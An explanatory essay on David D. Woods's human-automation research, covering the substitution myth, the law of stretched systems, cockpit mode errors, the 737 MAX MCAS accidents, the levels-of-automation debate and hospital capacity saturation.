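# David D. Woods on the substitution myth and the law of stretched systems

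## Who is David Woods, and what do his two claims say?

David D. Woods is an American researcher who studies how people and machines work together where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in cockpits, nuclear control rooms, hospitals, space missions and, more recently, teams that run large software services. He is professor emeritus at the Ohio State University. He and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel founded cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their machines as one unit doing mental work. He also helped found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep enough spare capacity to cope with events they did not plan for.

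Woods makes two claims throughout his writing. The first is that when a machine takes over a person's task, other things change too. He calls the belief that nothing else changes the substitution myth. The second, the law of stretched systems, is that organisations soon use new capability to do more, and to do it faster.

### From the control room to the cockpit

Woods finished his doctorate in psychology in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators struggled to work out what was happening inside it. Westinghouse, which built reactors, hired him that year for its research centre in Pittsburgh. He recalled on the podcast Profound that a room of engineers greeted him as "our new cognitive guy" and asked how people had gone wrong in the accident and how computers could help. He told them he had left the book on that in his office, though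 no such book existed.

In *Anomaly response*, Woods and Hollnagel call the accident a "fundamental surprise" that set off international efforts to re-examine how teams of operators handle emergencies and to redesign control rooms around digital displays. The research began the following year, with researchers watching operators handle simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. Woods and Hollnagel recount that one operator would walk over to the reactor displays, and the observers could not tell how he knew to look there. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. If an engineer had written that job down as a list of tasks, the list would have left out whatever the operator was noticing, and a new control room built from it might have removed it.

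The 1980s brought expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing a fault or an illness. Woods and his colleagues tried some of them in the way handbooks of the time recommended and found them brittle, meaning that they were useful well within their limits but suddenly performed poorly at those limits. Ordinary cases regularly reached them.

Woods moved to Ohio State University in 1988. A short biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits him with leading the pioneering studies of flight-deck automation during the 1990s, in work with NASA. Resilience engineering grew out of a run of failed NASA missions that began in 1999 and ended with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The university's *David Woods* page dates the field to those years and lists him as an adviser to the board that investigated the Columbia accident.

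### Fitts's list

Woods directs the first claim against function allocation, the practice of dividing a job into tasks and giving each to whichever of human or machine does it better. Its classic tool is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his co-authors published in 1951, in a report on the future of air traffic control. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to roughly this:

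| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
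| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Engineers later nicknamed Fitts's list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts's programme of training, design and automation also aimed to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

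Several entries are plainly out of date, but Woods objects to the method itself. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that deciding "who does what" fails because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what practitioners do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. When an autopilot takes over routine flying, for example, the pilot has a new job of monitoring and gets less practice at flying by hand. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines get along together.

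De Winter and Dodou think critics have treated Fitts unfairly, and they are right about the 1951 report. The report referred only to "present-day machines". It warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose manual skill, and that nobody should assume people can monitor a complex machine and take control when it breaks down. De Winter and Dodou also reject Woods's charge that the list treats technology as a simple substitute for people, because distinctively human abilities are so central to it. That reply is weaker, because a designer can give people full credit for judgement and improvisation and still make the assumption Woods disputes, that the tasks stay the same when the performer changes.

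They have a better point about usefulness. An engineer must at some stage decide whether to automate a given function, and can get an explicit answer from Fitts's list but not from theories of human-machine cooperation. However, by 1962 Fitts himself had called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### The joint cognitive system

Woods's alternative was to change what designers measure. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he described an imaginary but typical expert system of the time. The user starts a session, the machine controls the gathering of data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers judge the system by how often the machine's answer is right. The user is left to feed in data and catch bad answers.

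That second job is harder than it looks because the user remains responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers. The user may end up rejecting everything, or may stop overriding the machine for fear of the consequences of a mistaken override. Catching errors also takes expertise, which fades without practice. Woods quotes an account of circuit designers whose software lays out a whole chip except for five wires. The engineer who has to finish the layout does not know why the program put anything where it did, and must rethink the problem from the beginning.

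A joint cognitive system is the person and the machine taken as a single unit, and on this view the goal is to maximise the pair's performance. Woods cites analyses of an automatic monitor whose alarms a person then checks. The pair did better or worse than the machine alone, depending on how the designers had set the alarm and how busy the person was. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a monitor catches 99 of 100 real faults but also raises 900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is genuine. If a busy operator starts ignoring half the alarms, more or less at random, the pair catches only about 50 of the 100 faults.

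Woods did not oppose automation. In the same article, he accepted an automated decision system as a viable answer when the problem was a dangerous environment, and suggested a machine working in parallel with the person when the problem was forgetfulness. He objected to going from "human diagnosis is not as good as I would like" to "therefore I will build a machine for diagnosis" without asking which part of the diagnosis was going wrong.

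### The two claims

Woods made both claims in a short conference paper, *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002). The first is that "adding or expanding the machine's role changes the cooperative architecture", meaning the arrangement of who does what, who informs whom and who checks whom. Woods calls the opposite belief a myth because advocates of new technology keep returning to it, often in sophisticated forms. De Winter and Dodou trace the term "substitution myth" to an earlier paper, *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997).

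A machine may do the task very well without contradicting Woods's claim. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) told his audience, "Autonomy is powerful - just don't stand nearby when it goes off". The claim is also compatible with job losses. A ticket machine can sell tickets perfectly well, and the clerk may be out of work. The claim concerns the station that remains, where somebody else now has to deal with the passenger whose card fails, or perhaps nobody does. A company that replaces staff with software is therefore a counterexample only if everyone else's work stays as it was.

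Under the law of stretched systems, "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and as soon as an improvement arrives, people exploit it to reach a new intensity and tempo. Tempo is the pace at which events occur and people must respond. Woods drew the wording from a study of the Gulf War. According to the paper, organisations use up their advances in this way "under pressure from performance and efficiency demands", so an organisation without such pressure might use the gain to shorten working hours instead. Woods gives no figures for how much of a gain the stretching absorbs or how quickly.

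This works only if the gains are real, since nobody can exploit a capability that does not exist. Woods and Sarter, in their 1998 report for NASA, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, grant that cockpit automation improved both economics and safety before they turn to the new problems it brought. On Profound, Woods said more generally that new technology succeeds, and that its success changes the scale at which things happen, moving overload and risk around without removing them.

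In the 2002 paper, "law" loosely means a regularity that researchers have noticed by watching what happens when designers ignore it. Woods concedes that such laws are odd because designers can choose to break them, but he argues that designers who do so can't avoid the consequences.

In the same paper, Woods offers "Norbert's Contrast", named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He describes machines as literal-minded and unable to tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. This seems awkward for a critic of Fitts, because it resembles another list of what people and machines are each better at. The difference may be slight, but Woods treats these traits as starting points to which people and computers return unless someone keeps investing effort, so a designer can work against them.

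### What follows when new technology arrives

Both claims belong to a six-part pattern that the 2002 paper takes from *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (Woods and Dekker, 2000). In an invented example of the pattern, four hospital pharmacists fill 400 orders a day by hand. The hospital buys a robot to pick and pack the drugs and promises the pharmacists a quieter day.

1. New capabilities increase demands. The robot fills an order in thirty seconds where a pharmacist took about five minutes. Wards stop keeping their own stock, doctors change prescriptions later in the day, and the management, seeing idle capacity, has the pharmacy supply a second hospital. It now handles 700 orders, and a stoppage that once annoyed four people reaches every ward by lunchtime.
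2. Clumsy use of the technology adds complexities of its own. The robot's screen shows one order at a time and warns of every possible drug interaction, however trivial, mostly during the afternoon rush. Real cockpits have had a comparable surplus: Woods, in *Decomposing automation*, counts at least five different mechanisms for changing altitude on the computers of a commercial jet.
3. Practitioners adapt, because they are the ones who must get the drugs out. The pharmacists tape a handwritten list of urgent orders to the side of the robot. They click through the warnings in batches, and the most experienced of them keeps an eye out for the few that matter.
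4. The complexities and adaptations surprise the designers, who had meant to abolish paper and to make the warnings a safeguard.
5. Occasionally a failure breaks through. One evening a temporary pharmacist, who has picked up the clicking but not the watching, dismisses a warning about a doubled dose. A patient falls ill.
6. The adaptations hide the difficulty from designers and reviewers. For months the drugs had gone out on time, so nobody upstairs had seen a problem. The reviewer opens the log, finds that the system displayed the warning and the pharmacist dismissed it, and writes "human error".

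The law of stretched systems appears in the first part of the pattern, where the hospital responds to a faster robot with more orders and tighter deadlines. The substitution myth appears before the pattern starts, when the hospital believes that the robot will pick drugs and nothing else will change. The first four parts show what that belief leaves out.

The sixth helps to explain why the belief survives. People who have adapted well to their work make it look easy, which hides the difficulties they are handling. Woods calls this the law of fluency. When something goes wrong, according to *Perspectives on Human Error*, those with a stake in the system tend to blame unreliable individuals for undermining equipment that otherwise worked as designed. If a hospital decides that an erratic pharmacist is the problem, giving more of the pharmacist's work to a machine looks like the remedy, as it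 did at the start.

The same concealment makes the pattern hard to test. A workplace that runs smoothly may have no hidden difficulties, or skilled people may be covering them up, and someone has to watch the work to tell which. Woods built the pattern from such observational studies, but the 2002 paper doesn't report how often all six parts occur together or how many workplaces stop at the first.

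### Main texts, 1994 to 2025

- 1994: *Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, on the computers and the hindsight that lie behind verdicts of operator error.
- 1996: *Decomposing automation*, on devices that look simple and complicate the work.
- 1997: *Automation surprises*, the handbook chapter that gave the substitution myth its name.
- 1998: *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a summary of the cockpit studies for NASA.
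- 1999: "Watching People Watch People at Work", his address as president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which Hancock, in *The Human Face of Technology*, records as the first such address to appear as a web report.
- 2000: *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, the source of the six-part pattern.
- 2002: *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, the short statement of both claims.
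- 2002: *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, the attack on function allocation.
- 2005 and 2006: *Joint Cognitive Systems*, two volumes with Hollnagel on the foundations and recurring patterns of the field.
- 2006: *Resilience Engineering*, the book that set out the newer field.
- 2015: *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, slides that look back over 35 years of automation.
- 2018: "The theory of graceful extensibility", on how systems stretch as they near their limits.
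- July 2025: "How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings", an article with Dane Morey for AI Frontiers.
- 2025: *Outmaneuver Complexity*, McGrath and Rivera's podcast interview, on what Woods calls the second AI gold rush.
- December 2025: *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, slides on designing software agents for joint work with people.

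## How does automation change human work and create new kinds of error?

Automating part of a job creates new work. Someone has to instruct the machine, watch how it carries out the instructions and fit the result into everyone else's work. Much of this work falls at the busiest moments. Automation also makes new kinds of error possible, such as a pilot mistaking which setting a machine is in.

### From a presidential address to a list of myths

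Woods made his case to his profession in 1999, as president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Howell recalls in *The Human Factors-Ergonomics Parade* that Woods deplored how its members were always cleaning up after the parade of new technology. Woods and Hollnagel later cited the written version, by Woods and Tinapple, for the idea that replacing people with machines is no longer the issue once designers treat people and machines as one unit.

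Dekker and Woods had asked how people and machines could work together. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to. Christoffersen and Woods add that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that are hard to work with.

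In 2013, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues applied the argument to drones and robots in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The sixth myth they list is the belief that machines will work as simple substitutes for human ability, or multipliers of it. They think outsiders easily believe this because they see people finish a task faster with a machine's help and conclude that the machine has boosted an old skill, when the people are now using a different set of skills. Designers who believe the myth produce clumsy automation, and may then try to fix it by adding more automation.

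The substitution myth is a wrong prediction about what a new machine will change. Woods uses a similar-sounding phrase, the component substitution fallacy, for a mistake people make after an accident. Investigators find a faulty part and stop there, as if a better part would have made the whole system safe. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter describe the underlying mindset as "either this electronic box failed or that human box failed". Such an investigator may be right that the part was faulty and still miss how the accident came about.

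### The work that automation adds

Bradshaw and colleagues set out the myth's promises beside what they say happens in practice, in a table that goes back to the 1997 chapter *Automation surprises*. Its eight rows, in simpler words, are these:

| Promise | Practice |
|---|---|
| Better results, with a machine doing part of the same work | The work itself changes, and so do people's roles |
| Less work for people | New mental work, often at the wrong times, and demands to do more |
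| Attention free for the right answer | More activities to keep track of |
| Less knowledge required | New knowledge and skills required |
| A machine that works on its own | A machine that has to work well with people and other machines |
| The same feedback as before | New roles that call for new kinds of feedback |
| More flexibility | More features, options and modes, with new types of error |
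| Fewer human errors | Fallible people and machines, whose coordination can break down |

Bradshaw and colleagues present the right-hand column as empirical results, but it contains no rates, so it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a forecast for any particular machine.

A late runway change shows how several rows of the table can apply at once. Suppose a controller assigns an airliner a different runway ten minutes before landing. A pilot flying by hand turns towards the new runway and adjusts the descent. A pilot using the flight computer must find the right page, enter the new approach, and then check that the route is the one she meant and that she knows how the aircraft will descend. She must also tell her colleague, because the aircraft's next few turns depend on entries he did not see her make. She has to do all this while the radio is busy and the aircraft is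 getting closer to the ground. An hour earlier, in level flight, the same computer had left both pilots with little to do.

According to Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, people have more to monitor and more to tell each other as trouble grows or tempo rises, so any extra work of dealing with a machine comes when they are least able to take it on. One complaint they collected from pilots was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

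Cook and Woods found extra work of this kind in operating theatres, where teams had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. *The ironies of human factors* retells the case. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff needed a display that the machine did not offer ready-made. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the sensor cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called up that window. The staff came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen.

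The cockpit studies also contradict the promise that automation reduces how much operators need to know. A training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Another thought the most important lesson was when to turn the automation off. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983. A company automates a job because the machine is more reliable than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine, even though the operator now gets less practice.

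### Mode errors and automation surprises

Cockpit automation also led pilots to make new kinds of errors. Sarter and Woods (1993) gathered several years of work on the subject for NASA, including an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. One paper in the collection takes its title from a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

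A mode is a state of a device that determines what its controls do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. The same kind of error can be far more serious in an aircraft. For example, a dial might set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. If a pilot enters 33, meaning 3.3 degrees, while the dial is in the other mode, the entry sets a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At 140 knots, that is about four times as fast as the pilot intended.

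That error is hard to assign to either the person or the machine. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, classes mode error as a breakdown of the human-machine system, because it requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes. If the device had only one mode, a pilot could still enter a wrong number but could not make a mode error.

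Some automated systems change mode on their own, in response to an earlier input, their internal logic or outside conditions, so pilots can lose track of the current mode without touching anything. Woods and Sarter call these indirect mode changes. They can lead to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays. For example, a crew may notice the problem only when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and there may then be little time to recover.

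They found such surprises most likely when the automation acts without a new instruction, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Most surprises ended harmlessly because the crew caught them. A few became what Woods and Sarter call "going sour" accidents, in which a minor event grows into a disaster through a series of small misjudgements and miscommunications between crew and machine.

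### The 737 MAX

Boeing equipped its 737 MAX airliner with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) reconstructs what the crews faced.

MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to counter a steep pitch-up that was not happening. According to Dekker and Woods, for every correction a pilot made with the elevator, the smaller moving surface behind the stabiliser, MCAS made one twice as strong in the opposite direction. It could stop after ten seconds, but it started again five seconds later if the false reading continued.

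The crew of the first aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610, did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the manuals or the training. The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its angle sensors gave different readings, but the alert did not work on 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the American regulator learned of it only afterwards.

MCAS was literal-minded in Woods's sense. Pushing the nose down is a sound response to a dangerous pitch-up, but the software had no way to detect that the situation was different. When Woods explains Norbert's Contrast in his 2015 slides, he gives people the job of realigning the machine's model with the world. The pilots had every reason to do this, but they first had to find out what was moving the tail and then be able to stop it.

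The Lion Air crew lacked observability. They could feel the nose dropping, but had no signal or training to help them connect it with MCAS. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told pilots about the system and instructed them to cut the electric power to the stabiliser and turn it by hand with a wheel. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power, but the aircraft was diving so fast that they could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. Their remaining option was to restore the electric power, which also restored MCAS. Their worst problem was directability, because they knew about the system but had no effective way to overrule it.

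The substitution myth applies less obviously to the 737 MAX, because MCAS did not take over a job that pilots had been doing. Instead, one aircraft replaced another. *The ironies of human factors* explains that MCAS was there to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, and Boeing insisted that pilots of the older models needed no further training. Airlines were meant to be able to change the aircraft without changing the pilot's job.

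Some engineers draw the simpler lesson that automation should use more than one sensor. Dekker and Woods reply that a false reading is only one reason a machine's model might not match the world, and that fixing each subsystem after it causes an accident leaves the wider risk in place. Both points seem right. A cross-check between two sensors would probably have prevented these crashes, so they are weak evidence that powerful automation must eventually fail. They are much stronger evidence that a crew can do little when the automation's designers have not planned for failure.

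After the crashes, many people said the automation had not failed, because they defined the system as the software and excluded the sensor. Researchers still disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson include breakdowns between people and automation as a class of automation failure, according to the summary in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024). They cite AirAsia Flight 8501, whose captain reset a flight computer in the air to deal with a series of spurious warnings and inadvertently disconnected the autopilot. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) attributes the problem to what the cockpit conveys to the crew, even when the automation works as designed.

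### Eighteen accidents and incidents

Two crashes of one aircraft type are limited evidence for a general claim. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using automation-centred process tracing. They followed each case through time to see how mismatches arose between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and whether and how they were resolved. Woods (2025) lists their findings in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

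Automated systems can interfere with one another. One system can hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft reaches a state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. Connections between systems can spread a fault and can make two supposedly independent backups fail together. Safety devices also create problems, since a missed warning delays the diagnosis and a false one can prompt the crew to do the wrong thing.

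The crew's main difficulty is often working out which system controls what. Changes can go unannounced, and control may return to the pilots late and abruptly. The automation's misbehaviour can also speed up events, leaving less time to understand it. Rayo and colleagues still conclude that crews play a central part in resolving these situations by reconfiguring the automation.

Nearly all of these findings are about what automation *can* do. Eighteen cases are enough to show that, but not how often it happens. Suppose that in ten million flights automation prevents fifty accidents and contributes to eighteen. An investigator who works from accident files will read about the eighteen but not the fifty. Adding more accidents to the sample would not help, because the flights that automation kept safe would still be missing.

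The US transport department's inspector general, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, says that airlines have long used automation safely, and cites an official estimate that it is on for 90 per cent of flight time. The airline industry counted 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2019, some 60 per cent fewer than in 2001. Automation can't explain the whole drop, since much else changed over those years, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that its new errors outweigh its benefits. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, studied 496 incident reports in a NASA database and found that pilots mostly rate automation well, but that in critical situations it can add to their mental workload and reduce their awareness of what is going on.

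### Levels of automation

In an experiment, the researcher decides when the automation fails, and so can compare how people perform when it works and when it doesn't. Many experiments rank designs by how much they hand over to the machine. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the example of a collision-avoidance device. In order of increasing automation, it might show the pilot all nearby aircraft, show only the most threatening one, suggest climbing or turning left, or order a climb. Wickens's "lumberjack" hypothesis, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails.

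In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined eighteen experiments to test the effects of increasing automation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently one thing rises or falls as another rises, but not by how much. Routine performance tended to improve as the degree of automation increased, with an average correlation of 0.51. But when the automation broke down and people had to take over by hand, their performance tended to be worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34). Their awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation (−0.29). Workload appeared to fall too (−0.24), though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Poorer performance after breakdowns and reduced awareness seemed most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

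These results support much of what Woods claims. Handing over a task changed how well people could do it afterwards, an effect that a believer in simple substitution would leave out. But routine work improved, and the possible drop in workload fits poorly with the second row of his table. Researchers also got these results using the kind of ranking that he and his co-authors reject.

Bradshaw and colleagues object that levels equate very different kinds of work and that designers can't always tell which of two arrangements is higher. A mission also consists of many functions that run at once and change as the mission proceeds, and the work may be divided differently in each. The US Defense Science Board, whose report prompted their article, had advised the Pentagon to stop debating definitions of levels.

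Researchers later disputed whether the levels of automation predict anything in real workplaces. David Kaber, who had run some of the experiments, acknowledged that their results conflicted but wanted to refine the models, partly because designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answered that after 65 years it was time to consider abandoning the models. Only four of the eighteen experiments included anyone other than students. Among those four, routine performance was better with more automation in one, worse in one and no different in two. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, in which performance did not change with more automation and awareness of the situation improved.

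They also gave examples from industry. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

This criticism is also a problem for Woods, because if results from students tell us little about experts, they can't show that experts cope poorly when automation fails. The nuclear operators' awareness also went the opposite way from what his account would suggest. But five studies settle very little. Onnasch and colleagues cite one of the four, in which Sarter and a colleague tested airline pilots, as a case where people did worse when the automation failed.

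Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach against Kaber's doubts, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could both be useful in design. His 2021 talk gives better evidence for it. In one experiment, people controlled a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or on full autopilot. The first six runs had no faults, but on the seventh the coordinates were wrong. Performance with the autopilot, which had been the best in the routine runs, was then the worst. The guidance line had also improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

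The other experiment used 48 people with experience of air traffic control, which partly answers the complaint about students. An aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart, until it failed by recommending a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. The half who also had a display of the aircraft's heights coped with this first failure much better than the rest. Wickens's term for providing such information is transparency, which is close to what Woods means by observability. The two sides agree more about what to build than their quarrel over levels suggests.

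Bradshaw and colleagues, who are on Woods's side of the debate, concede that designers can make a good case for minimising human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. They add that the most challenging deployments of their day, such as NASA's rovers and military drones, kept experts in crucial roles. They do not explain why factories differ, but the literal-mindedness of machines may be the reason. A manufacturer can fence off a robot, feed it identical parts and stop the line when one arrives crooked, so conditions seldom depart from the robot's model of them. Airlines have much less control over their conditions, which include the weather.

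## Why does new capability lead to faster and more complex operations?

According to the law of stretched systems, when a new tool saves an organisation time or effort, the organisation soon uses the saving to do more work, and to do it faster. Its staff may then have as little slack as before, or less, while more people depend on them.

### A workshop in Chicago and a history of the Gulf War

The law came partly from Larry Hirschhorn of the Wharton Center for Applied Research in Philadelphia. He was among some twenty researchers and about as many health care leaders who met in Chicago in December 1997 to discuss patient safety. In *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, Woods and Cook (1998) quote his remark that systems are always fully loaded: "As soon as there is some improvement, some new technology, we stretch it". They add in a footnote that the systems that move back to the edge of what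 they can do are those under resource pressure, a condition Hirschhorn left out.

The law's point about tempo came from a study of the Gulf War that Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner published in 1996. They observed that much of the equipment was designed to ease the operators' work and reduce fatigue, but commanders used almost every advance to ask people to "do more, do it faster and do it in more ...". Woods quoted the passage in 2002, replacing its military terms with general ones, and remarked that it could have come from a study of health care or air traffic management.

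Generalizing from armies to hospitals is a large step. A commander who leaves an advantage unused may lose to an enemy who uses theirs. A hospital has no enemy, so the pressure to use up every gain must have another source.

### Where the slack goes

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described one source of pressure. In his model, which Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* summarises, managers push for more output to keep the organisation solvent, while workers resist being overloaded. Both pressures move the work towards a limit beyond which accidents happen, but nobody knows exactly where that limit is. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, add that when people go a little past the accepted margin and nothing bad happens, they may come to treat the new position as normal.

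A clinic manager who buys a faster scanner might see an expensive machine standing idle for a third of the day and a long waiting list. Filling the idle hours would bring in money this month. Left idle, those hours would let the clinic catch up after a breakdown, but they earn nothing until one happens, so they look like waste. If a rival clinic buys the same scanner and promises next-day results, patients and their doctors will begin to plan around them, and neither clinic will easily be able to go back to the old pace.

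The manager can do this without being greedy or foolish. Cook and Woods (1998) note in *A Tale of Two Stories*, their report on the Chicago workshop, that medical advances had brought sophisticated treatment to larger and frailer groups of patients than ever before. Treating these patients stretches the system, but few people would want hospitals to have kept the slack instead.

### What happens to a queue

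A simple queue shows how the same tool can either shorten delays or lengthen them. The example is illustrative and not Woods's. Suppose one official handles applications that arrive at random. The average time from an application's arrival to its completion is:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

With both rates in cases per hour, the formula gives the time in hours.

| | Cases she can handle per hour | Cases arriving per hour | Mean time in system | Extra arrivals before saturation |
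|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 8 | 30 minutes | 25% |
| With the tool, same demand | 15 | 8 | about 9 minutes | 88% |
| With the tool, demand up by half | 15 | 12 | 20 minutes | 25% |
| With the tool, demand up by three quarters | 15 | 14 | 60 minutes | 7% |

In the last row the official completes 75 per cent more cases than she used to, which may well be worth a longer wait. But she has very little spare capacity. If arrivals rose from 14 an hour to 14.5 and stayed there, the average time would double to two hours. Before she had the tool, the same increase would have added only ten minutes.

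In the third row, the official is busy 80 per cent of the time, as she was at the start, but applicants wait less and she can still absorb a surge of the same percentage. This counts against a pessimistic reading of the law, because being as busy as before does not by itself make things worse. The harm in this example comes from running closer to the limit than before.

The formula assumes a single server, independent arrivals at a steady average rate, and handling times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that arrivals stay below the service rate. The times are long-run averages, so a queue would take a while to reach them. An office that books appointments could run closer to its limit with shorter waits. The formula also takes the arrival rate as given, so it doesn't predict whether demand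 will grow after the tool arrives. The law is meant to answer that question, which is about people.

### A hospital with no empty beds

Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where a surgical team finishing a routine operation could not free the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room needed an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed he needed still held a man who was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him.

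They call this "going solid", a term from nuclear power for a boiler that has filled completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it contains some steam, but without steam its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control. Empty beds in a hospital serve the same purpose as the steam, because they let one unit absorb a delay without passing it on to the next.

The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched the expected end of each operation to another patient's expected discharge, and senior managers joined in decisions about individual beds. Cook and Rasmussen also report a case in which doctors cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient, because the intensive care bed they had counted on did not come free. Staff in a full hospital have reasons to hide capacity, for example by claiming that a bed is still being cleaned.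 This protects their own unit but prolongs the shortage for everyone else.

Cook and Rasmussen blame better management and information systems, which had removed the inefficiencies that used to serve as buffers. They also point out that running full can pay well, since the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Both explanations fit the law, but Cook and Rasmussen do not compare the hospital's spare capacity before and after any particular improvement, so their case is good evidence of the effects of saturation but weaker evidence of its cause. They say that research on the subject is scarce and needs better measures. A hospital that is solid for five weeks was presumably not solid the rest of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Hirschhorn's "always".

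### Why nobody notices the margin shrinking

Skilled work looks easier than it is, a pattern called the law of fluency. Cook and Woods give an example from heart surgery, where staff delivered drugs with several computerised pumps that were easy to assemble wrongly. One practitioner set the pumps up before the patient arrived, ran them all at a high rate into a garbage pail for several minutes, and turned them down only when no alarm had sounded. Anyone who walked in later would have seen only working pumps, so a manager trying to save a few minutes in the morning could have cut the test that exposed assembly errors.

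Woods writes in the abstract of a plenary lecture that systems are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, but fail less often than their design would suggest because people fill the gaps. A low failure rate is therefore poor evidence of spare capacity, because staff may already be using all of it to prevent failures.

Woods calls what they supply graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch further when events go beyond what a system was prepared for. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguishes it from recovering after a disruption and from being built to withstand a wider range of disruptions. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when a failure is completely new, the operators have to improvise a response and change the system to carry it out. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*,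 he gives the example of early COVID-19 treatment, when hospital staff had to rethink how quickly to put patients with low blood oxygen on ventilators.

Improvising requires people who have time for it. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) describes a space shuttle launch in which a controller noticed hydraulic fluid leaking from a power unit. The controllers first calculated that the leak was too slow to require an abort. They then changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units, to learn more about the fault, and called in engineers and extra staff to rework the plans for docking and landing. The people on call could help quickly because they had studied the mission before anything went wrong, which an efficiency expert might have counted as waste on an ordinary day.

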